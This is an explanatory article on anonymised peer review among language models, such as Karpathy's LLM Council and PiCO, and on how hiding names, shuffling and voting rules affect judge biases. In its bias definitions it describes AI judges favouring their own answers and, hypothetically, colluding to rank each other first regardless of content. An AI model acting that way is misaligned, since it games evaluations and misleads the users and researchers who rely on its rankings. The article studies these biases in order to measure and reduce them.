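# Anonymised peer review among language models: does hiding identities reduce self-preference, reputation bias and collusion?

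## What anonymised peer review among language models is and what it is meant to prevent

In anonymised peer review among language models, several models answer the same question and then judge one another's answers without being told which model wrote which. A program collects the answers, replaces the models' names with neutral labels such as "Response 1", usually shuffles the order, and sends the full set to each model to rank or criticise. The rankings may be used to choose the answer a user sees or to place the models in a league table, or they may go to another model that writes a combined reply. A system that collects, reviews and combines answers in this way is called a *council*. One example is the LLM Council that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted in November 2025, as Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) reported.

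Anonymity serves the same purpose here as in academic refereeing, because a judge that cannot see the author's name should have only the work to judge by. Whether this holds for language models depends on the source of the judge's bias, since some biases are triggered by the name and others by the writing.

### Why models judge models

An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) used to score, rank or compare answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the usual reason for using one, which is that people judge a chatbot's answers best but are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures are cheap, but they count the words an answer shares with a reference text. This works badly for a story or a set of instructions, where many good answers share few words, as Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*.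 An LLM judge reads the answer, costs little, and can give reasons for its verdict.

An evaluation that relies on one judge inherits that model's biases, as *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) points out. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using a panel of smaller models from separate developers instead, partly to save money and partly so that no single model's taste would decide the outcome. Another common recommendation, found in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), is to use an *outside judge*, one that did not write the answer, and to choose it from a different model family.

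In peer review among language models, the models that write the answers also judge them, with no outside judge. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the protocol formally. Each of M models answers every question. For each question, each model then receives all M answers, including its own, in random order and without names, and ranks them all from best to worst. A voting rule, rather than a central judge, combines the M rankings into a final one. Other versions use scores instead of rankings. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), a peer-review scheme for medical questions, models score the reasoning behind an answer from 0 to 5.

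Suppose a panel has four models, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm, and that Ash and Birch come from the same developer. Each model answers every question and then ranks all four answers, including its own. If models favour their own answers or those of models from the same developer, two of the four rankings of Ash's answer are suspect, Ash's own and Birch's. The panel has no other model from Elm's developer, so at most one ranking of Elm's answer, its own, would be biased in its favour. The problem would be much smaller on a panel of twenty models from twenty developers, but most panels are much closer to four.

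### The biases in question

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bias from error. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error, because it misjudged the quality of the answer. A judge is biased when its verdict shifts systematically with something irrelevant to the answer's quality, while that quality stays the same.

*Position bias* is a change in judgement caused by where an answer appears in the list. For example, Cedar ranks Elm's answer first when it appears at the top and third when the program moves the same answer to the end.

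*Reputation bias* is a change in judgement caused by what the judge associates with a model's name. For example, Elm ranks an answer higher when it is labelled "Ash", a model praised often in Elm's training data, than when the same answer is labelled "Cedar". A false label would have the same effect as a true one, because the bias doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. For example, Ash puts its own answer first although Elm's is better. This bias is hard to establish because a strong model that ranks itself first may be right. Zheng and colleagues, who called it "self-enhancement bias", noted that it is also hard to study because researchers cannot easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

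Some self-preference may be error rather than bias in Zhou and colleagues' sense. If Ash makes a calculation mistake while answering, it may well repeat the mistake while checking, and it will then mark its own wrong answer as right and Elm's correct one as wrong. Ash would then rank its own answer above Elm's because of the repeated mistake, not because of a preference for its own style.

*Family preference* is a judge's tendency to favour answers by models from its own developer or model line. For example, Ash ranks an answer by Birch, a model from the same family, above a better one by Elm.

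*Conformity* means adopting another model's answer because others hold it, not because of its content. For example, Elm has the right answer, learns that the other three models agree on a different one, and switches without finding a flaw in its own working. Zhou and colleagues describe a related bias, called bandwagon bias, in which a judge favours whatever answer appears to have majority support.

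*Collusion* means that judges coordinate to favour each other. For example, Ash and Cedar might agree to rank each other's answers first, whatever the answers contain. But if they both prefer tidy bullet points and both write in them, they will rank each other highly without any agreement, and the results can look exactly the same. Judges can also make the same mistakes without coordinating. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the dependence between judges' errors as a problem in its own right, since a jury whose members get the same questions wrong gains little from a majority vote.

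### Through the name or through the text

Self-preference and family preference can influence a verdict in two ways. One is through the *name label*, the visible statement, true or false, of which model wrote an answer. The other is through the text: its style and format, its patterns of reasoning, and the knowledge and gaps that models share when they have learned from similar data.

The formal definitions in the literature make room for this split. Gu and colleagues describe an LLM judge as a function of two inputs, the material under judgement and the context around it, which is mostly the prompt. Zhou and colleagues go a step further and write the verdict as

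J(I, R, C) = f(Q, Z, C)

where I is the instruction, R the set of answers, and C the context of the judgement. Q stands for the qualities of the answers that matter for the task, and Z for features of the answers that do not matter, such as length or a confident tone. An ideal judge would depend on Q alone. Bias is what remains when Q stays fixed and the verdict still moves with Z or with C.

A name label above an answer belongs to C. *Blind judging*, in which the judge does not see the names of the models that wrote the answers, removes that part of C and leaves Z unchanged. If Ash favours its own answer because it is labelled "Ash", blinding should remove that preference. Blinding does nothing about a preference for Ash's own writing style, because the judge still sees the same sentences.

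Even without a name label, the text of an answer can lead a judge to favour its own work in two ways. The judge may have *self-recognition*, the ability to tell its own text from another model's without a label, and may then treat the answer as it would have treated a labelled one. Or it may favour its own text without recognising it, because it rates familiar prose as clearer and familiar arguments as more convincing. Recognition would also let reputation back in, since a judge that can identify Ash from the writing can recall what it has read about Ash.

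An answer can name its own maker in the text ("as a model trained by..."), and a program that replaces only the headings will miss it. Thorough editing can remove such mentions, but removing an answer's style requires rewriting it.

### Which measure is aimed at which bias

Blind panels usually remove the names, shuffle the order, and keep the judges from communicating. People tend to call all three measures "anonymisation", which makes it easy to miss that they serve different purposes.

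| Bias | How it enters | Measure aimed at it | What the measure leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position bias | Order of the list | Shuffling | The judge's habit, now spread evenly over the authors |
| Reputation bias | Name label | Removing names | Reputation that returns if the judge recognises the style |
| Self-preference | Name label or text | Removing names | Everything that enters through the text |
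| Family preference | Name label or text | Removing names | Everything that enters through the text |
| Conformity | Sight of other models' answers or verdicts | Separate judging, with no view of the other verdicts | Agreement visible in the answers themselves |
| Collusion | Messages between judges, or a prior arrangement | No communication; removing names also hides whom to favour | Arrangements that rely on a recognisable mark in the text |

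If Cedar always favours the first answer, shuffling the answers won't change that, but over many questions each author will come first equally often. On any single question, the author who comes first still has an advantage. This matters more to a user who wants one good answer than to a researcher who wants an average over a thousand questions.

Conformity is harder to prevent by hiding identities. A judge in peer review has to see the answers it is judging, so it can see when three out of four agree. Withholding the other judges' verdicts removes one source of pressure, but not this one. Debate designs go further and deliberately let models read each other's arguments. Hiding names there may stop a model from deferring to one particular speaker, but the model can still see when three others disagree with it.

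### The precedent in human refereeing

Journals and conferences have argued for decades about whether referees should know whose work they are reading. In *single-blind* review, referees see the authors' names, but authors do not learn who the referees are. In *double-blind* review, neither side knows who the other is. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes the best-known experiment on the question in computer science, which took place at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining.

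They split the referees at random into two equal groups and showed only one group the authors' names and affiliations. These appeared in the conference software, since the PDFs were anonymous for both groups. Each of 500 papers went to two referees from each group, though 47 papers ended up with three reviews instead of four. Referees saw only their own reviews, and the experiment stopped before the discussion phase, so they could not adjust their reviews to match each other's.

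The analysis estimated how likely a single-blind referee was to recommend acceptance, given the paper's quality as scored by the double-blind referees. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63, an author from a top university by 1.58, and an author from a top company by 2.10. If a paper had a 20% chance of a positive review, a famous author would raise it to about 29% and an author from a top company to about 34%. Referees who could see authors' names also bid to review fewer papers, an average of 19.9 against 24.9, and their bids favoured papers from top universities and companies.

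These figures deserve some caution. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that the statistical test can find a bias where none exists. If famous authors write better papers on average, the analysis can attribute some of that quality to the authors' fame. This is because it corrects for quality using the scores of just two double-blind referees per paper, and those scores correlated at only 0.38. In their simulations, the false alarm rate could reach 50% or more, instead of the intended 5%. They also objected that papers were not assigned to referees at random. They did not claim that the WSDM finding was wrong, and WSDM moved to double-blind review from 2018.

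Okike and colleagues avoided the quality problem by sending every referee the same text, in a study described by Tomkins and colleagues. They submitted a fabricated manuscript to referees of an orthopaedics journal under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 referees who finished, those who could see the names were significantly more favourable. Given this result, the WSDM experiment probably detected a real effect, even if its exact multipliers are too high.

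Clues to authorship in the text can bias human referees too. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, cites a study of three double-blind conferences that asked referees to guess the authors. Between 70% and 86% of the reviews offered no guess, but of those that did, 72% to 85% named at least one author correctly. In a parallel to family preference, referees reach more positive decisions on authors who share their scientific lineage or country, according to *The present and future of peer review*. A shared lineage is likely to show in the methods and vocabulary as well as in the names. A later field experiment with 530 conference submissions, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, called double-blind review "not a cure-all", but found that visible names did not improve the reliability or validity of the reviews enough to justify the risk.

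Peer review among models differs from scholarly peer review in one way that bears on self-preference, the bias of most concern in model panels. Conferences try to keep referees away from papers in which they have a stake, and no conference would knowingly let an author referee her own paper. Under the protocol of Gao and colleagues, the answers each judge reviews include its own.

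## How model councils and peer-ranking systems carry it out

Blind peer review is easy to follow from start to finish in Karpathy's LLM Council because the whole procedure fits in a few hundred lines of code. Karpathy wrote the project over a weekend, largely with AI assistance, and told users he would not support it, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. Summaries of the project are vague or wrong on some points that matter for blinding, such as whether a model ranks its own answer. The code, which the developer blog Akillness reprints with comments, makes these points clear.

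### The LLM Council, step by step

The default council consists of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4. The program sends the user's question to all four at once, and each answers without seeing the others' answers. If one fails to reply, the program continues with the rest.

The program then pastes the answers into a single prompt under the headings "Response A" to "Response D". The prompt describes the answers as anonymous and from different models, and includes instructions to give the strengths and weaknesses of each answer, then rank them from best to worst. Each council member receives this prompt in a new conversation, with no record of having answered the question itself.

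In the reprinted code, each of the four judges ranks all four answers, including its own, and nothing in the prompt indicates that one of them is its own. VentureBeat describes each model as reviewing the answers of "its counterparts", which suggests, contrary to the code, that a model's own answer is left out.

The program letters the answers in the order in which the configuration file lists the models, without shuffling them, and sends every judge the same ranking prompt. Unless a model fails to reply, GPT-5.1 is therefore Response A on every question, Gemini is B, Claude is C and Grok is D. Gao and colleagues randomise the order, but here a bias towards the first answer would help GPT-5.1 every time.

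Two smaller details also tie a model's rank to its letter. The prompt's example of a correctly formatted reply puts Response C first, which could nudge an undecided judge towards Claude. And if a judge omits the heading "FINAL RANKING", the program collects every mention of a response in the judge's text, in order of appearance, and treats the result as the ranking. A judge that simply discusses A, B, C and D in turn would then count as having ranked GPT-5.1 first. Both effects may be small, but shuffling would spread them over all the models with almost no extra effort.

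The program also inserts each answer unedited, so a remark by Grok that xAI built it would reach all four judges.

### The chairman sees the names

In the last step, a "chairman" model writes the answer that the user reads. Its prompt contains the question, the four original answers and the full text of the four reviews. The code puts the model's name above each answer and review, so this step is not blind, unlike the judging.

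The default chairman, Gemini 3 Pro, also sits on the council. It reads its own answer alongside those of the other three members, each labelled with the model's name. Any reputation bias or self-preference triggered by names may therefore still affect the final answer, even if the letters kept it out of the rankings.

In the chairman's prompt, the reviews refer to Response A or Response C, but the answers carry model names, and the prompt doesn't explain which letter belongs to which model. The chairman can match them because the answers appear in the same order as before, but if it gets the order wrong, it will apply a criticism to the wrong answer. Labelling the answers with the same letters instead would solve this problem and hide the model names.

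The program computes an average rank for each model and shows it to the user, but it doesn't give the averages to the chairman or instruct it to follow the top-ranked answer. The average ranks come from the blind stage, while the model that writes the final answer has seen all the names.

Other developers have changed these details. The design document for a council in Nous, a framework for the programming language Elixir, keeps the model names in the chairman's prompt and adds the average ranks. The chairman therefore sees which model wrote each answer and how the panel rated that model, which gives reputation bias more opportunity to affect the result. A version by the developer 28AXE shuffles the answers before review, according to its own description, and also passes the combined rankings to the chairman. "An LLM council with anonymised review" can therefore mean several procedures, and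 a result from one may not hold for another.

### From four rankings to one

Karpathy's program combines the rankings by averaging the places each answer received. Suppose Ash, Birch, Cedar and Elm rank one another's answers as follows.

| Judge | Ash's answer | Birch's answer | Cedar's answer | Elm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Birch | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Cedar | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
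| Elm | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Average rank | 1.75 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Ash's average rank is (1 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 1.75, and Elm's is (2 + 3 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 2.00. A lower average is better, so Ash wins. Voting theorists call this method the Borda count. It treats every step in a ranking as equally large, so a judge that finds Elm's answer far better than Ash's has no more influence than one that finds it slightly better.

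Ash's win depends on its vote for itself. Deleting the four places that the models gave their own answers, which lie on the diagonal of the table, removes only part of that vote. Ash's average becomes (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2.00, and so does Elm's, but Elm's average still includes the second place it got because Ash ranked itself first. To remove the vote completely, the program has to renumber each ranking as if the judge's own answer had never been in it. Ash's ranking becomes Elm, Birch, Cedar; Birch's becomes Ash, Elm, Cedar; Cedar's becomes Elm, Ash, Birch; and Elm's becomes Cedar, Ash, Birch. Elm now wins with an average of 1.33, ahead of Ash with 1.67, Cedar with 2.33 and Birch with 2.67.

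Whether the second result is better than the first depends on which answer is best, and the table doesn't show that. If Ash's answer is best, Ash voted accurately and the renumbering gave the win to the wrong model. Leaving out self-votes also means that a different set of models judges each answer. If Ash is by far the most careful judge on the panel, its own answer is the only one it doesn't judge. A stricter rule would also drop Birch's vote for Ash, since the two come from the same developer, leaving only two votes on Ash's answer.

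Self-votes matter less as a panel grows. If n models rank the whole panel, a model that moves itself from last place to first in its own ranking improves its average rank by (n − 1)/n places. The scale has n − 1 steps from top to bottom, so the gain is 1/n of the scale, or a quarter for a panel of four and a twentieth for a panel of twenty. In a council as small as Karpathy's, letting models rank themselves could easily change the winner.

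### PiCO: learning which reviewers to trust

A plain average also gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. In *PiCO*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this without human judgements to calibrate against. They aimed to rank the models, not to produce a single good answer for a user.

All the models in the pool answer the same open-ended questions. The program shuffles the answers and forms anonymous pairs, and randomly chosen reviewers from the pool decide which answer in each pair is better or declare a tie. The paper describes the reviewers as "other" models, although its formulas do not rule out a model reviewing a pair that includes its own answer. Each reviewer s has a weight w_s between 0 and 1, which expresses how much its verdicts count. A model's score is the sum of the weights behind its wins:

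G_j = Σ w_s, over all comparisons that model j won, where s is the reviewer

If Cedar has a weight of 0.9 and prefers Elm's answer to Ash's, Elm gains 0.9 points. If Birch has a weight of 0.4 and prefers Ash's, Ash gains 0.4.

The weights come from what Ning and colleagues call the consistency assumption: models that answer better also judge better. If this holds, a model's weight as a reviewer should go up and down with its score as an author. The program therefore searches for the weights that

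maximise Consistency(G, w)

where the measure of consistency is the Pearson correlation, which is highest when scores and weights rise together in a straight line. The program also removes the lowest-scoring model from the reviewers and repeats the search, until 60% of the models no longer review.

Ning and colleagues tested this on 15 models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-13B, using three collections of questions for which people had already ranked the models. They measured agreement with the human rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

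| Method | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of reviewers | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Count of all reviewers' votes | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| PRE (weights from a qualification exam) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Claude 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| PiCO | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The gain is easier to see with Kendall's rank correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots, PiCO scored 0.77 and the majority vote 0.58. Ignoring ties, PiCO ordered about 88% of the pairs as people did, compared with 79% for the majority vote. Claude 3, which was not one of the 15 models, matched PiCO's Spearman figure on the same data, so one strong outside judge can do about as well as a weighted panel of weaker ones.

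The evidence for the consistency assumption is weaker than these results suggest. Ning and colleagues also tested weights that fell steadily from the best model to the worst in the human ranking. These barely improved on equal weights: 0.75 against 0.74 on MT-Bench, 0.82 against 0.80 on Chatbot Arena and 0.79 against 0.77 on AlpacaEval. Giving the weakest models the largest weights did worse, with 0.70, 0.72 and 0.69, which gives the assumption some support. But the learned weights scored between 0.84 and 0.90, well above the weights based on the human ranking, so much of the gain must come from something other than favouring stronger models. Perhaps the search gives almost no weight to a few very poor judges, which a steady decline would not do.

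The objective also cannot distinguish good judgement from shared taste. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar all write long answers in bullet points and rate such answers highly, while Elm favours short ones. The three would raise each other's scores, and a search for consistency would then give their judgements more weight and Elm's less. The correlation could be just as high if the long answers were worse. On the three collections tested, the models' shared taste was evidently close enough to people's that this did not spoil the ranking.

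Every method that used the pool's reviewers worked from the same anonymous comparisons, so the gains in the table come from weighting the verdicts. The gains are not evidence that anonymity improved the verdicts.

### The Language Model Council: twenty models and a subjective task

*Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024) found less support for the consistency assumption. In that study, 20 models from eight organisations wrote, took and judged a test of responding to someone describing a conflict with friends, family or colleagues, a task with no single right answer.

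Each of the 20 models turned five short scenarios from an existing test of emotional intelligence into detailed first-person dilemmas, for a total of 100. Every model then responded to every dilemma, with a suggested maximum of 250 words. To judge the 2,000 responses, the council compared each model with a single reference model, Qwen-1.5-32B, rather than with every other model. Judges chose from four verdicts: A much better, A better, B better or B much better. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the program counted contradictory verdicts as a tie. A model's score estimates how often it would beat the reference model, based on 4,000 judgements (100 dilemmas, two orders and 20 judges).

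Qwen-1.5-110B came first with a score of 65.6, ahead of GPT-4o with 59.2, although it ranked 20th on Chatbot Arena at the time. Zhao and colleagues suspected that their choice of reference model explained the result. Qwen-1.5-110B competed only against a smaller version of itself, which may have made its strengths unusually easy to see. If so, the advantage came from the design of the comparison, and hiding the names could not have removed it.

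As a check against human opinion, 102 people compared responses by nine of the models and gave 1,343 ratings. The council's ranking matched theirs more closely than any single judge's did. This is good evidence for using a panel, at least on a subjective task, but it doesn't show which features of the panel matter.

The study also measured self-preference as the difference between the score a model gave itself and the score the whole council gave it. Twelve of the 20 models rated themselves higher than the council did, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a slight self-bias. Even that may be too strong, because if each model were as likely to underrate itself as to overrate itself, twelve or more would still overrate themselves about a quarter of the time. The measure is also skewed for inconsistent judges. A model that often changes its verdict when the order changes produces many ties,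 which pull all its scores towards 50, including its own. Fourteen of the 20 models had council scores below 50, so an inconsistent judge among them would seem to favour itself even if it had no preference for its own work. The ranking stayed much the same when Zhao and colleagues left out the self-judgements, as one would expect when a self-vote is only a twentieth of the total.

In the council study, a model's skill as an author had almost no relation to its skill as a judge. Its score on the task had a correlation of −0.09 with its ability to separate the other models clearly, and of −0.12 with its consistency when the order of answers changed. This conflicts with PiCO's central assumption, but the two studies measured different things. A judge can be consistent and still disagree with people, so these correlations don't test whether better authors agree more with people. PiCO's pool also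 ranged from GPT-3.5-Turbo down to early open models such as Dolly-12B, some of which could hardly follow judging instructions, while most of the 20 council members were competent. Among models of similar ability, being the best author is probably a weak sign of being the best judge. Councils such as Karpathy's consist of leading models, which are closer to each other in ability, so there is little reason to weight their votes by how well they write.

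Developers have since replaced nearly all the models in both studies, so the rankings are out of date, but the study designs and the observations about shared taste remain more relevant. Zhao and colleagues read 1,000 of the judges' explanations and found that judges favoured practical, clear and well-structured responses and marked down short ones. The bottom four models all averaged fewer than 200 words. Gemini-1.5-pro came last with an average of 115, while its predecessor Gemini-1.0-pro came fourth with 228. If all twenty judges prefer longer answers, they will tend to agree in marking down a short one whether or not they know which model wrote it.

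As with PiCO, the main experiment never shows judges the names of the models that wrote the answers. It shows that large panels can work with unnamed answers, but not that naming the models would make them work less well.

### What councils do in use

Karpathy's experience is consistent with the suspicion that the models share a taste. He used his council to read book chapters and, as VentureBeat reported, found the models "surprisingly willing to select another LLM's response as superior to their own". They consistently praised GPT-5.1 as the most insightful and ranked Claude last. Karpathy disagreed, finding GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferring Gemini's more condensed answers.

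Karpathy's first remark is weak evidence against self-preference. On a panel of four equally good models, an unbiased judge would put another model's answer first three times out of four. A judge that put itself first half the time would be heavily biased but would still choose another model "quite often", in his words. Detecting the bias would require counting how often each model ranked itself first and comparing this with how often the other judges ranked it first.

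The preference for GPT-5.1 has at least three possible explanations. Its answers may have been better, and Karpathy's taste unusual. The judges may all favour long answers. Or, if he ran the council with its default settings, GPT-5.1 may have gained from always being Response A. Under those settings Claude would have been Response C, which the sample ranking in the prompt puts first, so Claude's low rank suggests that the sample had no large effect. Shuffling the answers would have ruled out position as an explanation, but only a comparison with human readers could separate the other two.

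In *LLM councils show groupthink*, a post on his newsletter Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan (2026) looked at what happens to good ideas when a council combines several answers. He ran 16 open-ended prompts, eight on strategy and eight writing tasks, through three kinds of committee. In the simplest, another model blended the individual answers into a final version. The second followed the LLM Council, with peer review and then a chairman. In the third, a model picked the best answer.

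To compare the results, Krishnan had Claude Sonnet break each answer into small units, such as a mechanism, an observation or an image, and then grouped the units that meant the same thing. Two judges rated the ideas from the individual answers without knowing which model had produced them or whether a committee had kept them. He then counted how many of the highly rated ideas reached the final text.

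Most good ideas found in only one model's answer were lost. Plain blending kept 22% of them and the peer-review council kept 24%. With only 16 prompts, that difference is too small to credit peer review with any improvement. One lost idea was to recover damaged customer data by asking users to confirm doubtful details, such as a shipping address, at their next login. The peer-review council kept more of the good ideas that several models had found independently, about a third.

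Krishnan concludes that peer review gives consensus ideas an extra advantage, but cautions that there were few shared ideas to count. Another of his results supports this caution. The committee that picked one answer kept about 37% of the good ideas found in only one answer and 24% of the shared ones. Picking one of three answers at random should keep a third of the ideas found in only one answer and at least two thirds of the shared ones, since a shared idea appears in at least two of the three. The 37% is close to chance, but the 24% is far below it. Either the sample of shared ideas was very small or ideas were matched unreliably between texts, and either problem would also affect the peer-review council's figure of a third.

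The test did not isolate the effect of hiding names. Krishnan did not run the same council with names visible to the judges, and peer review also differed from blending by adding rankings, written criticism and a longer prompt for the chairman. Karpathy's remarks do not isolate the effect either. Doing so would require the same judges to rank the same answers, presented in the same order, once with names and once without.

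Krishnan compares the push towards consensus to a 1980s finding by the psychologists Stasser and Titus that groups tend to discuss what several members already know and neglect what only one member knows. If the push is real, anonymity would probably not weaken it, because the judges and the chairman can still see when unsigned answers agree.

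## Shuffling the order of answers against position bias

An answer's place in the list has no connection with its text, whereas authorship can show in the writing style. Shuffling therefore evens out position bias over many questions, however strong the bias is and even if nobody knows which positions the judges favour.

### The position-effect model

Suppose a judge's score for answer i has three parts:

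S_i = q_i + b(p_i) + e_i

Here q_i is the quality the judge sees in the answer, b(p_i) is what the judge adds or subtracts because the answer is in position p_i, and e_i is random noise that averages zero. The gap between two answers is then

S_i − S_j = (q_i − q_j) + (b(p_i) − b(p_j)) + (e_i − e_j)

A fixed order keeps the position term b(p_i) − b(p_j) the same on every question. When the order is random, each answer is equally likely to land in any of the n positions, so its expected position effect is the average of b(1) to b(n). This average is the same for every answer, so it cancels and the expected gap is q_i − q_j.

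For example, Ash and Elm both write answers worth 7 out of 10, and every judge on the four-model panel adds 0.6 points to whichever answer comes first. If Ash always comes first, it averages 7.6 and Elm 7.0. More judges would only measure this false gap more precisely. Judges with opposite position biases might cancel each other out, but a panel can't rely on that. Under a random order, Ash and Elm both average 7.15.

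Shuffling adds noise. In any one judge's list, Ash comes first a quarter of the time, Elm a quarter of the time, and neither of them half the time. The false gap is therefore +0.6, −0.6 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.42. If the program draws a separate order for each of the four judges, the standard deviation of the panel's average gap falls to 0.21. If it shuffles once and sends all four judges the same list, the standard deviation stays at 0.42. Averaged over 1,000 questions, it falls to about 0.01 under either scheme.

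Some systems repeat the judging without changing the order. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver for visual puzzles that runs its judge three times on the same list of candidates, and lists the fixed order as a known limitation. Repeating the run reduces noise but not position bias. The same is true of using four judges in the default LLM Council.

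### Two equal answers and a judge that prefers the first

For example, a judge might compare two equally good answers, one by Ash and one by Elm, and pick the first one 70% of the time.

| Procedure | Ash wins | Elm wins | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash always first | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Random order | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Both orders, consistent verdicts only | 21% | 21% | 58% |

Under a random order, Ash wins 70% of the comparisons in which it comes first and 30% of the others, which averages to 50%. In the last row, the judge sees each pair in both orders, and the program keeps the verdict only if the same answer wins both times. If the two verdicts are independent, Ash wins both with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and so does Elm. The program therefore keeps 42% of the pairs, half won by Ash and half by Elm.

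Real verdicts on the same pair are rarely independent. Suppose instead that the judge always picks the first answer in 40% of pairs, and in the other 60% prefers one answer whatever the order, Ash in half of them and Elm in the other half. It still picks the first answer 70% of the time, but the program now keeps 60% of the pairs. The amount of data this procedure discards therefore depends on more than the size of the bias.

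When one answer is better, averaging over both orders still favours it but understates its lead. Suppose an unbiased judge would pick Elm's answer 60% of the time. If the position effect multiplies the odds for the first answer by 7/3, as in the 70/30 example, the judge picks Elm's answer 78% of the time when it comes first and 39% when it comes second, an average of 58.5%. For a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time, the average falls to 53.7%. Detecting Elm's lead would then take about seven times as many comparisons as with an unbiased judge.

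Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derive the size of this loss. Let x be the difference in quality, γ the judge's sensitivity to it, β the position effect and σ the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Averaged over both orders, the better answer wins with probability

m(x) = ½[σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)]

At x = 0 this is exactly ½, so equal answers tie. The slope of m at that point is γσ(β)σ(−β). Converting the slope back to log-odds means dividing it by m(1 − m), which is ¼ here, and the result is

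4γσ(β)σ(−β) = γ(1 − D²)

where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equal answers than the second. In the 70/30 case, D is 0.4 and the judge keeps 84% of its sensitivity. In the 90/10 case, D is 0.8 and it keeps 36%. Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with the sensitivities of 15 real judges on questions set aside for the test, and the two matched closely.

Position bias matters for panels that give better judges more weight, because a judge with a strong position bias can seem barely able to distinguish good answers from bad ones, even if its underlying judgement is sound. In one of the datasets, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 judges in sensitivity once the analysis accounted for position.

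Keeping only consistent verdicts has the opposite effect. If the verdicts are independent, the 70/30 judge picks Elm's better answer in both orders 30.4% of the time and Ash's 13.5% of the time. Elm then wins 69% of the remaining pairs, although an unbiased judge would prefer it only 60% of the time. This method removes the position bias completely but overstates Elm's lead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends counting inconsistent verdicts as ties instead. If each tie counts as half a win, Elm is back at 58.5%, the same as with averaging.

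### How strong the bias is in recent judges

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described position bias in LLM judges, and *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (Wang and colleagues) showed that swapping the order of two answers could change the verdict. The bias has been widely known since then, and newer judges still have it, to very different degrees.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 judges, from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to small open models, 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with each pair shown in both orders. The judges gave the same verdict in both orders in 64.8% of comparisons. They chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% and whichever came second in 4.2%. In most of the rest, the verdict presumably changed between a tie and a win. Random inconsistency would favour each position equally often, so the difference of about 11 percentage points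 is the clearest sign of position bias.

How often a judge contradicts itself when the answers are swapped reflects both position bias and random noise. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three judges on 1,120 answer pairs in both orders. The two verdicts contradicted each other in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Noise could account for much of the first two figures, but noise alone can't explain the third, because a judge that picked at random between a win, a loss and a tie would contradict itself only about 67% of the time.

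Stronger judges generally do better, though not uniformly. Zhou and colleagues placed the better of two answers first in 500 pairs and then swapped them. Their benchmark measured how many originally correct verdicts became wrong:

| Judge | Correct verdicts lost after the swap |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 9.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8% |

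This test detects only a bias towards the first position. A judge that favours the second would keep choosing the better answer after the swap, so it would look robust. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, chose the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. If the order were shuffled, that judge would choose each answer about half the time, regardless of quality.

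The direction of the bias also varies, sometimes within the same model. In *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the second position on pairs of news summaries. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is within chance. Counting how often the first answer wins gives weaker evidence than a swap test, because the first answers may have been better. Even the human annotators in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues chose the first answer in 58% to 64% of untied judgements on most criteria. Still, it would be unwise to correct a judge's results on one task by the amount of bias measured on another.

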